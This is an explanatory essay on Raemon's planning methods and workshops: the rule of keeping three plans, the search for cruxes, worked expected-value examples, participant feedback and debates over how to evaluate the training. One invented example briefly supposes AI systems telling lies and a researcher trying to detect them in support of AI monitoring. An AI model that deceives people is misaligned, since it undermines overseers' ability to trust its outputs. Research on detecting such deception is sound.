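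Raemon has since put less weight on recording predictions. *Finding Cruxes* (2026) advises people to concentrate on finding cruxes and to word them just well enough to help them think. Many people enjoy Fatebook for a couple of weeks and then stop, and Raemon now tells them not to worry much about that. This makes the method easier to keep up, but it removes the part that most resembles a feedback loop. Someone who finds cruxes but never checks a prediction may feel that their planning has improved without being able to tell whether it has. In a review after a year, Raemon had not turned the prediction habit into "a clearly useful skill" either. While writing the review, however, Raemon applied the habit to a current project and realized that, by default, nobody would be using the project a year later.

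### Why three hypotheses

By September 2024, Raemon was recommending at least three plans. *Skills from a year of Purposeful Rationality Practice* extends this to hypotheses in general, since a plan is a guess that an action is the best way to achieve a goal. People with only one hypothesis get tunnel vision and may not notice that it is doomed. With two, they tend to treat each new fact as support for one or the other. Having three makes it more natural to think of a fourth.

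A person comparing plans must actually believe in all of them, so adding two bad ideas to a favorite doesn't count. One way to find a believable alternative is for the person to imagine learning that the current plan definitely won't work and ask what they would do then. The answer must be true, but it needn't be easy to justify.

Duncan Sabien's *Split and Commit*, a forerunner of the rule, recommends keeping at least two hypotheses about any important question because most people have only one. Raemon agreed that the newer rule was basically a reformulation. *Bayes' Law is About Multiple Hypothesis Testing* gives a good reason to have more than one plan: a plan's expected value means nothing until it is compared with the best available alternatives. The case for three plans rather than two rests on Raemon's experience. Raemon later compressed the advice into "3 plans, 2 frames, and a crux",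 where at least two of the plans frame the problem differently and the crux is something that could change which plan one prefers. The participant who wrote *Reflections on the Metastrategies Workshop* was not fully convinced by this formula, but saw it as a way to avoid going down rabbit holes.

### A month-long project

In an invented example, a researcher has 30 working days to find out whether lies told by AI systems can be detected. The wider strategy is to give AI companies better ways to monitor their systems, and an alternative strategy would be to study how training produces lying. For the current goal, Plan A is to repeat an existing experiment on a larger system, and Plan B is to try a new detection technique. At the tactical level, the researcher could write new code or adapt a colleague's.

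Plan A would be worth 1, in whatever unit the researcher cares about. Plan B would be worth 3 if the technique works, which has a probability of 0.3, and nothing otherwise. On average Plan B is worth 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, so a researcher who had to choose immediately should choose Plan A.

The crux is whether the new technique works at all. The researcher writes down "on 100 test answers, the technique will pick out at least 70 correctly" and gives it a 30% chance. A small trial would take two days and, for simplicity, would settle the question with certainty. If the technique works, the researcher follows Plan B, and if not, Plan A. Assuming that each plan's value shrinks in proportion to the time lost, the expected value is

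(0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1) × 28/30 ≈ 1.49.

The trial raises the expected value by almost half, even though Plan B is worse than Plan A on average. The gain comes from being able to drop Plan B when it fails. It shrinks quickly if the conditions are less favorable:

| Situation | Expected value with the test |
|---|---|
| Two-day test, Plan B as above | 1.49 |
| The test gives the wrong answer 20% of the time | 1.25 |
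| Plan B has only a 10% chance of working | 1.12 |
| Plan B is worth only 1.5 if it works | 1.07 |
| The test takes 10 days | 1.07 |
| The test takes 12 days | 0.96 |

In the last case the researcher would do better to start on Plan A without testing anything. The break-even point is a little over 11 days. Real projects are harder to calculate, because a paper that misses its deadline may lose all its value and the 30% is a guess.

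In a comment on *Reflections on the Metastrategies Workshop*, Raemon describes looking for cruxes that rule out about half the possibilities. This is a good way to learn as much as possible from one question, but it doesn't account for the stakes. If Plan B had a 50% chance of being worth 1.2, the two-day test would raise the expected value only to 1.03. If Plan B had a 5% chance of being worth 10, the same test would raise the expected value to 1.35, even though the answer would nearly always be no.

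### An hour's work

Raemon also uses a quick version for tasks of 30 to 60 minutes. Raemon says it takes a couple of minutes, almost always produces two alternatives that feel real, and quite often finds a better way to reach the goal. Someone who has spent too long on one part of a project might consider switching to a different method or project, talking to their boss, or taking a break. They then ask what would make one of these options clearly better and check their gut expectation, usually without recording anything.

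During an open session at one workshop, Raemon had to choose between helping participants and improving the workshop. Both options served the goal of getting more good hours of research on existential risk, but helping would benefit the people in the room, while improving the workshop would benefit later participants. One crux might be how many later participants there would be, which can be roughly estimated in seconds.

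Two minutes of planning leave 58 minutes of an hour, so the planning has to make the remaining time about 3.4% more valuable on average to make up for the time it takes. Someone who often works on the wrong thing can easily gain that much, but a person doing routine work they understand well may not.

### How often is there a much better plan?

A commenter on *Rationality Research Report* thought that people who look for 100x plans will mostly waste their time. Finding such a plan takes a broad search through ideas very different from the default, and most situations don't contain one. Many people have already worked on most practical problems, and the best solutions tend to look boring. Commuting by helicopter would be faster than driving, for instance, but driving is still better given the cost. The commenter expected planners to search for a brilliant idea, fail to find one, refine the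 obvious plan, and then realize they should have just started. The commenter had once hoped that clever rationalists would win with unconventional ideas, but had come to believe that one creative person usually can't outdo tens of thousands of smart people trying things.

Raemon replied that the method is for people with deep, ambitious goals in areas that lack established practices. *The Cognitive Bootcamp Agreement*, which Raemon asked people to read before a later workshop, describes that workshop as intended for people with decision-making power on a large project that tackles confusing problems.

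The reply deals with commuting but only partly with research. The commenter had already allowed that long-term research programs might deserve careful planning, but still expected only small improvements from it. The commenter's best argument, that many competent people have removed the obvious inefficiencies, is much weaker in a young field with few researchers. But the lack of feedback that leaves good plans undiscovered also makes them hard to recognize. In the invented example, a plan worth 10 justifies a two-day test if its chance of working is 5%, but not if the chance is 0.5%, which lowers the expected value to 0.98. Few people can tell those two probabilities apart in a field like alignment, and the calculation leaves out the time spent thinking of the plan.

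Another commenter suggested coming up with two plans and choosing between them. The second plan probably won't be ten times better, but finding two plans is an easier goal and builds the habit of looking for alternatives. Raemon agreed that this was a necessary intermediate step, and the final routine relies on it more than on the prospect of a tenfold gain.

Much better plans may also come from luck. When Raemon asked one workshop participant which actions had been most valuable in the past year, many of the answers involved publishing a post or going to an event and meeting someone by chance who gave them money or came to work for them. Raemon "grudgingly" admitted that exposing oneself to such luck mattered more than being good at metastrategy. In *Metastrategy = Cultivating good "luck surface area"?*, Raemon partly takes this back, arguing that seeking out luck is a large part of metastrategy,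 and usually the more important part for finding plans 10 to 100 times better. If metastrategy includes seeking out luck, the routine should include some plans whose main benefit is unpredictable. The third and fourth steps handle these plans worst, because participants can't write precise predictions about people they haven't met.

### Giving up a favorite and comparing the rest

Raemon thought the hardest part might be leaving a favorite plan for a better one. The new plan may not achieve some of what made the old one attractive, and the person may have to grieve for that. The change is less painful if they already believe in their alternatives. So workshop participants spent an afternoon doing real work on their best alternative plan, to make it start to feel like something they might do.

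But before people switch plans, they need a way to tell that the other plan is better. This requires a common unit, and Raemon called estimating the value of plans "my weakest skill in the skill tree". Players of *Luck Be a Landlord* can measure everything in coins, but players of *Polytopia*, a more complex strategy game, have to work out what to measure. In research, even a natural unit can be hard to apply. Raemon tried to compare projects by how many hours of research they would add, but one person's hour may be worth much more than another's, and it isn't clear how to weight them.

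*Finding Cruxes* suggests partly getting around this by looking for the point where a decision would change. Suppose someone expects a plan to take a month. They ask whether they would still do it if it took a year, then six months, then three, until they are unsure. If they would drop it at three months and are confident it will take less than two, they don't need a better estimate. The same method works for money or the number of users. Raemon will sometimes build a LessWrong feature for ten people if they are very good users.

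A threshold can settle whether one plan is worth the effort it takes, but choosing among several plans requires comparing their benefits. If five plans are equally good and a person's estimates have independent random errors of the same typical size, the highest estimate will on average be too high by 1.16 standard deviations of that error. A person with rough estimates and many plans will therefore often find one that looks much better than the rest when it is not. The small test in the fifth step is the best protection against this, because a plan that only looks better can fail the test before the person has given up anything for it.

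## Running the workshop and judging whether it helped

In early 2024 Raemon tested the exercises with scholars from the MATS program. *Rationality Research Report* describes a one-day class in basic metacognition, which used the physics puzzles, and individual sessions in which three scholars practised planning on *Baba Is You*. Raemon also tested other ideas, such as looking for a bug in a small program without running it. In a rehearsal of the planning exercises, Raemon, Eli Tyre and Robin Goins made at least five plans for their own goals, examined the assumptions behind each and roughly estimated its value. Different people lacked very different skills, and Raemon wasn't sure how to build a single program that would reliably teach all of them.

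The colleague who doubted that anyone can teach deep habits of thought had a more specific worry about MATS. Alignment research seemed to require those habits, but trying to teach them to every MATS scholar was not promising because the program did not select strictly enough. The colleague thought it would be better to teach one important skill that many people lacked. The workshop moved in that direction, so its results provide little evidence about the original disagreement, which was about months of training.

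### Four days in spring 2024

Nine people came to the first full workshop, which Raemon ran with Tyre. Beforehand, the participants sent in their plans for the next week or two and for the next one to six months. Some had explicit plans, some had only a process they expected to follow, and some had very little.

On the first day, participants solved a dot-and-grid puzzle without being told the goal, worked on a GPQA question, and played *Luck Be a Landlord*. They predicted how each exercise would go. On the second day, they worked through the prompts about their larger plans and wrote up at least two plans they found compelling. The next morning they chose their own short exercises, and in the afternoon they did real work on their second-best plan. On the last day, they planned the following week, predicted which habits they would still be trying after a week, a month and a year, and looked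 for ways to keep them up. People mostly worked alone while Raemon and Tyre went around talking to them.

Two people dropped out partway through. According to the *"Fractal Strategy" workshop report*, nobody made a major change to a long-term plan, though Raemon wasn't sure this was a realistic goal for one workshop. One participant's original plan became a step in a new plan, and they might not take that step for a month or two. Another put more weight on keeping options open, and two became keener on ideas they already had. One kept their six-month plan but realized they badly needed a vacation. Two said they basically no longer had a concrete plan, after spending much of the workshop on how they plan in general. That could mean they had recognized that their plan was bad or had lost a usable one.

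The feedback form asked participants to rate how worthwhile the workshop was from 1 to 7, where 4 meant about the same as whatever else they could have been doing. It also asked for the most they would have paid, both for this workshop and for an ideal version tailored to them.

| Question | Answers | Average |
|---|---|---|
| How worthwhile? | 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7 | 5.5 |
| Most they would have paid | $300, $300–400, $500, $800, $1,500, $1,500 | about $825 |
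| Most they would have paid for an ideal version | $2,000, $3,500, $3,500, $4,000, $5,000, $5,000, $10,000 | about $4,700 |

Raemon rounded the two prices to $800 and $5,000. Some people added that they would pay more if they had more money or if the time and place suited them better. The table omits those higher figures.

The high ratings are probably not due to chance, even with so few people. If ratings above and below 4 had been equally likely, all six people who chose something other than 4 would have rated above it only once in 64 times. The missing ninth rating doesn't matter much either, since even a 1 would have lowered the average only to 5.0. But the ratings may not show that the methods helped. People gave them to the person who had just taught them, before they could know whether any new plan would work. They had also just spent four days away from their usual work, thinking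 about what to do with their lives, and might have valued that almost as much without the methods. Only a comparison with a similar retreat that didn't teach the methods could show how much they added.

The prices are a little more informative because people have to weigh the workshop against other uses of their money. Someone who would give up four days and also pay $800 thinks the benefit exceeds the value of those days by at least that much. But nobody had to pay, and the average doesn't show that three people named $500 or less and three named $800 or more. Raemon thought the people who got more out of it were at a stage in life where planning was what held them back. The prices people gave for an ideal workshop mostly measure how much they like the idea, but they also suggest what was missing, since one participant would have paid $2,000 more for extra help and coaching.

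These figures affected whether Raemon would continue. Nine people paying $800 each would bring in $7,200, which would have to cover two trainers, a venue and weeks of preparation. Raemon wanted to charge sustainable prices, partly to cover expenses and partly because a workshop that changed people's plans ought to be worth paying for. Grantmakers could also subsidize the workshops. For the next two, Raemon planned to charge $500 and then $1,000 per person.

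The workshop did not convey the planning routine well. Two participants found that the skills fitted together, and another two could see roughly how they might, but most never saw them as one framework. Raemon had thought of the "fractal strategy" framing only the day before the workshop and spent the four days working out how to explain it. In Tyre's experience, workshops tend to start working well on the third attempt. The participant Raemon considered the most experienced planner still benefited from loosely structured practice on the skills they found most important, which was close to Raemon's original idea, before the planning routine existed.

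Raemon also concluded that it might be better to teach whole teams. Participants from different fields could not give one another detailed criticism because they lacked the technical background. An organization's decision-makers would already know one another's work and would have the resources to carry out a new plan.

### A participant's view of the October workshop

*Reflections on the Metastrategies Workshop*, the fullest account by a participant, is by a research lead at Timaeus, an AI safety research organization, who attended a shortened workshop of two and a half days on October 4–6, 2024. The research lead was already enthusiastic about deliberate practice and had the authority to act on new plans, so the account is closer to a best case than a typical one.

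The participant thought the biggest effect may have been a reminder that they could step back and examine how they were working. Many of their habits had become automatic, and they had been too busy to keep improving them. They also wanted to do much more "live logging", which means writing down thoughts while working on a problem. They saw it as a shortcut to noticing what one is thinking, and it also leaves a record to review. The participant worked on three *Baba Is You* levels and realized only afterwards that the same habit had held them up each time. They had ruled out possibilities too early because they were sure they knew how the world worked. In one case they were convinced they had found the only solution, and when it failed, they immediately found the right one. They suggested that people could try to get the same benefit earlier by pretending that their favorite solution is impossible.

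The participant also noticed getting upset when other people solved puzzles faster. Someone else at the workshop was skeptical of metastrategic brainstorming until they got stuck, tried it and almost immediately got unstuck.

The participant valued the workshop at roughly $1,000 to $10,000, and speculated that it could be worth more than $100,000 to someone who tried hard to adopt the methods and had enough influence to use them. They also guessed that a few weeks of applying the methods had already saved them days of work in expectation over the next few months. Most of that benefit was still to come when the account appeared, less than three weeks after the workshop. The participant could easily imagine having saved months if they had fully absorbed the lessons at the start of the year, but that would have taken more practice than the workshop offered.

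The participant criticized parts of the workshop. It threw people in at the deep end, and the participant thought there were gentler ways to introduce the ideas. They wanted Raemon to demonstrate the tools, and hoped for cases from science or history in which a documented planning method had led to obviously better plans. They also thought planning without experiments commonly leaves people with the wrong lesson, that they can never think anything through successfully. They considered experiments that need few resources enormously valuable.

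A commenter on this account was not persuaded that skills from constrained puzzles would carry over to real plans, but would find it convincing if the tools got the participant unstuck on a big problem that had already held them up for a while. This is a better test than asking whether people feel they plan better, because the participant had already failed to solve the problem before the workshop. People sometimes solve old problems without training, so it would take several such cases to show much.

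### Substitutes for a controlled trial

In the agreement participants read before the workshop, Raemon admits to having no perfect way to tell whether it is working for them and offers several imperfect ones. Puzzles only vaguely resemble real work, but participants know within a couple of hours whether they got them right. Nobody can score a new long-term plan on the spot, but participants can compare it with their old one and predict whether, a year later, it will seem worth having thought of. During hour-long blocks of real work, they predict whether a new strategy will pay off and then check. After six months, they ask themselves whether they still use anything from the workshop and whether it seems useful.

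For a workshop later in October, Raemon planned to add a whiteboard. Anyone who found a strategy that helped them solve a problem would write it there with their initials, and anyone else it helped would add theirs. The person whose strategies helped the most people would win a prize. The advantage over the other checks is that someone other than the strategy's inventor has to find it useful, but this still measures help with the workshop's problems rather than with participants' jobs.

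The six-month check is more relevant and harder to do well. In Raemon's 2023 practice club, a coach named Lynette described checking in with clients after a year. Most had trouble remembering what they had worked on, let alone what had made a lasting difference. They might have benefited and forgotten why, or nothing might have changed. A record made at the time, such as a stored prediction, would help distinguish these cases.

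Raemon made one such prediction about the method's use at Lightcone. It gave a 10% chance that, six months later, Raemon would have suggested to a colleague within the past week that they make multiple plans and pick the best. The estimate was low because most ideas that seem brilliant at first don't work out. Six months later, Raemon had made the suggestion several times that week. This is good evidence that the habit lasted, at least for its inventor, but weak evidence that it helps, because the prediction was about Raemon's own advice and not how anyone's plans turned out.

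Raemon reported other signs of progress in late 2024. Colleagues who felt stuck said that Raemon's prompts helped them in the moment, and several times a day Raemon noticed something more important to work on and switched to it. Raemon also basically never felt stuck on impossible-looking problems any more, but gave this little weight because people easily deceive themselves about whether an approach is good. One downside was headaches from "overthinking". A more demanding test was Raemon's goal of using these techniques and language models to double Lightcone's productivity within 12 months, in a way that would be obvious to outsiders. Raemon was willing to bet on the outcome.

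In a self-review in early 2025, Raemon concluded that the main aim should be for people to become fluent enough in new skills to use them in their day jobs, so that practice is worth the time it takes instead of being an exhausting extra. Many of the techniques took about an hour to do properly, which people would rarely spend, so Raemon wanted versions that take five minutes or even 30 seconds. Raemon also recommended going through a list of prompts every morning, even on days when people hardly need it, so that the habit is there when they do. The list should be written down because that makes it easier to improve. Former participants could join a practice club that met about once a month to review the previous month. The club charged a fee, partly to keep out people who weren't serious.

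In the same review, Raemon responded to calls for a randomized controlled trial. The objections that there had been no trial and that the trial Raemon had sketched was too expensive were both common, which Raemon found odd. Raemon replied that a trial would show only what works on average for some group, while the deciding question for most people was whether the training would help them in their own job.

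This is only half convincing. People who have already attended can look at their own results, but someone deciding whether to spend four days and $1,000 has none yet, and the average for similar people would be their best guide. Self-tracking also can't separate the effect of training from the effects of a new manager, an easier project or another year of experience. CFAR's 2015 survey questioned 135 people before and after its workshops and was far larger than anything Raemon did, but a before-and-after comparison can't separate these effects either.

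Raemon has a stronger case about how much work a controlled trial would take. Suppose nine people attend a workshop and nine similar people, chosen at random, wait for a later one. The trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit at the usual 5% significance level only if the benefit were at least about 1.3 standard deviations, which is very large for any kind of training. Learning from errors improved people's software skills by 0.44 standard deviations, and detecting an effect of that size would take a little over 80 people in each group. Raemon would have had to run many more workshops, and would still have needed a good way to measure planning.

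### Fifteen minutes a day or two years

Raemon thought the most reasonable objection to practice was that it takes too much time, using up the few hours when people think best. In an essay from early 2025, Raemon proposed about 15 minutes a day of focused practice on skills that people need for their most important projects, leaving the rest of their best hours for the projects themselves. Raemon's own practice combined debugging code and deciding what to do that day. Raemon also recommended at least one longer push, since about 20 hours is often enough to make a beginner's gains in a new skill.

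One critic thought this greatly understated the effort. The critic could name only two people who had gone from unremarkable to reasonably impressive through deliberate training, the alignment researchers Nate Soares and Alex Turner. Both had taught themselves a lot of technical material, trained themselves to stop and look for a concrete example at points most people gloss over, and worked on the emotional barriers that got in their way. The critic estimated the total at a year or two of full-time effort, spread over three to five years, and thought that occasional short reviews would miss most of the benefit.

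The gap between the two proposals is very large. Fifteen minutes on each of 250 working days comes to about 63 hours a year, so it would take 32 years to reach 2,000 hours, which is roughly one year of full-time work.

Counting hours exaggerates the disagreement somewhat, because much of what Soares and Turner did was technical study that many researchers do anyway. The critic also picked them because they succeeded, and nobody knows how many others put in as much effort and gained little. Their cases suggest that a large improvement takes a lot of work, but they don't show that a small amount of practice is useless. Raemon's 15 minutes can be worthwhile if they prevent an occasional wasted week. Raemon also thought they might make people ten times better at dealing with confusing problems, which is harder to believe.

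Another commenter doubted that people could keep up even the short version, because abstract, distant goals do little to motivate the part of the mind that controls effort. Raemon replied that people with mixed feelings about their goals should resolve those feelings first.

Raemon had put about six months of work into this over a year and a half, and described the results as promising enough to continue but not enough to persuade a skeptic. With enough momentum, Raemon hoped to have something visibly impressive in about a year. Raemon was frustrated at having to make the case for the work at all, and asked skeptics what they expected to work better.

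### What became of the workshops

A reader nominated *Skills from a year of Purposeful Rationality Practice* for LessWrong's annual review of 2024 posts. The reader praised Raemon for keeping alive the site's original aim of improving human reasoning, but said Raemon seemed not to have continued the work. The reader agreed that the skills were probably good to have but found it hard to make time to train them.

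Judging by Raemon's later posts, the reader was right about the workshops. Between mid-December 2025 and August 2026, Raemon published no workshop report and none of the visibly impressive results hoped for in the essay, but may have run sessions without writing about them. Raemon has since described a strategy of spending two years mainly on "waking up humanity" to the risks of AI, which may explain why no reports or results appeared.

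Raemon remained interested in training and, besides the advice on finding cruxes, proposed a month-long program called Thinkhaven in April 2026. Participants would write a 500-word journal entry and ask a new question every day, and publish a 2,500-word piece every two weeks. They would have mentors with different styles of thinking, and assistants to help when they got stuck. Raemon tried the format for a week and produced two drafts, neither satisfactory. Thinkhaven keeps the regular practice but has no answer key, so participants would not get the clear feedback that the physics puzzles provided.

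A commenter asked whether any improvement would last beyond the month. Raemon was confident that people can learn to keep finding new ideas, but expected them to lose the skill if they had no reason to use it in their ordinary lives, like someone who gets fit at a boot camp and then goes back to a desk job. The daily prompts and the practice club were meant to solve this problem.

AI tools also raise the question of which skills people should practise. When CFAR announced new workshops, a commenter argued that from 2026 onward better reasoning would come from people working with AI systems, and that training in purely human techniques missed this. Raemon had long had some interest in combining the two. The 2024 research report suggested that human assistants who track a researcher's goals and attention could serve as prototypes for software that was not yet reliable enough. By early 2025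 another LessWrong user was building an AI-supported system around Raemon's exercises and planned to collect data on whether they helped participants in a research fellowship.

Under Raemon's proposal for Thinkhaven, participants may use language models for research but must write the required words themselves. Questions that a model can simply answer are not the interesting part of the exercise. Participants would still have to decide what to ask and fit the answers into a larger picture.
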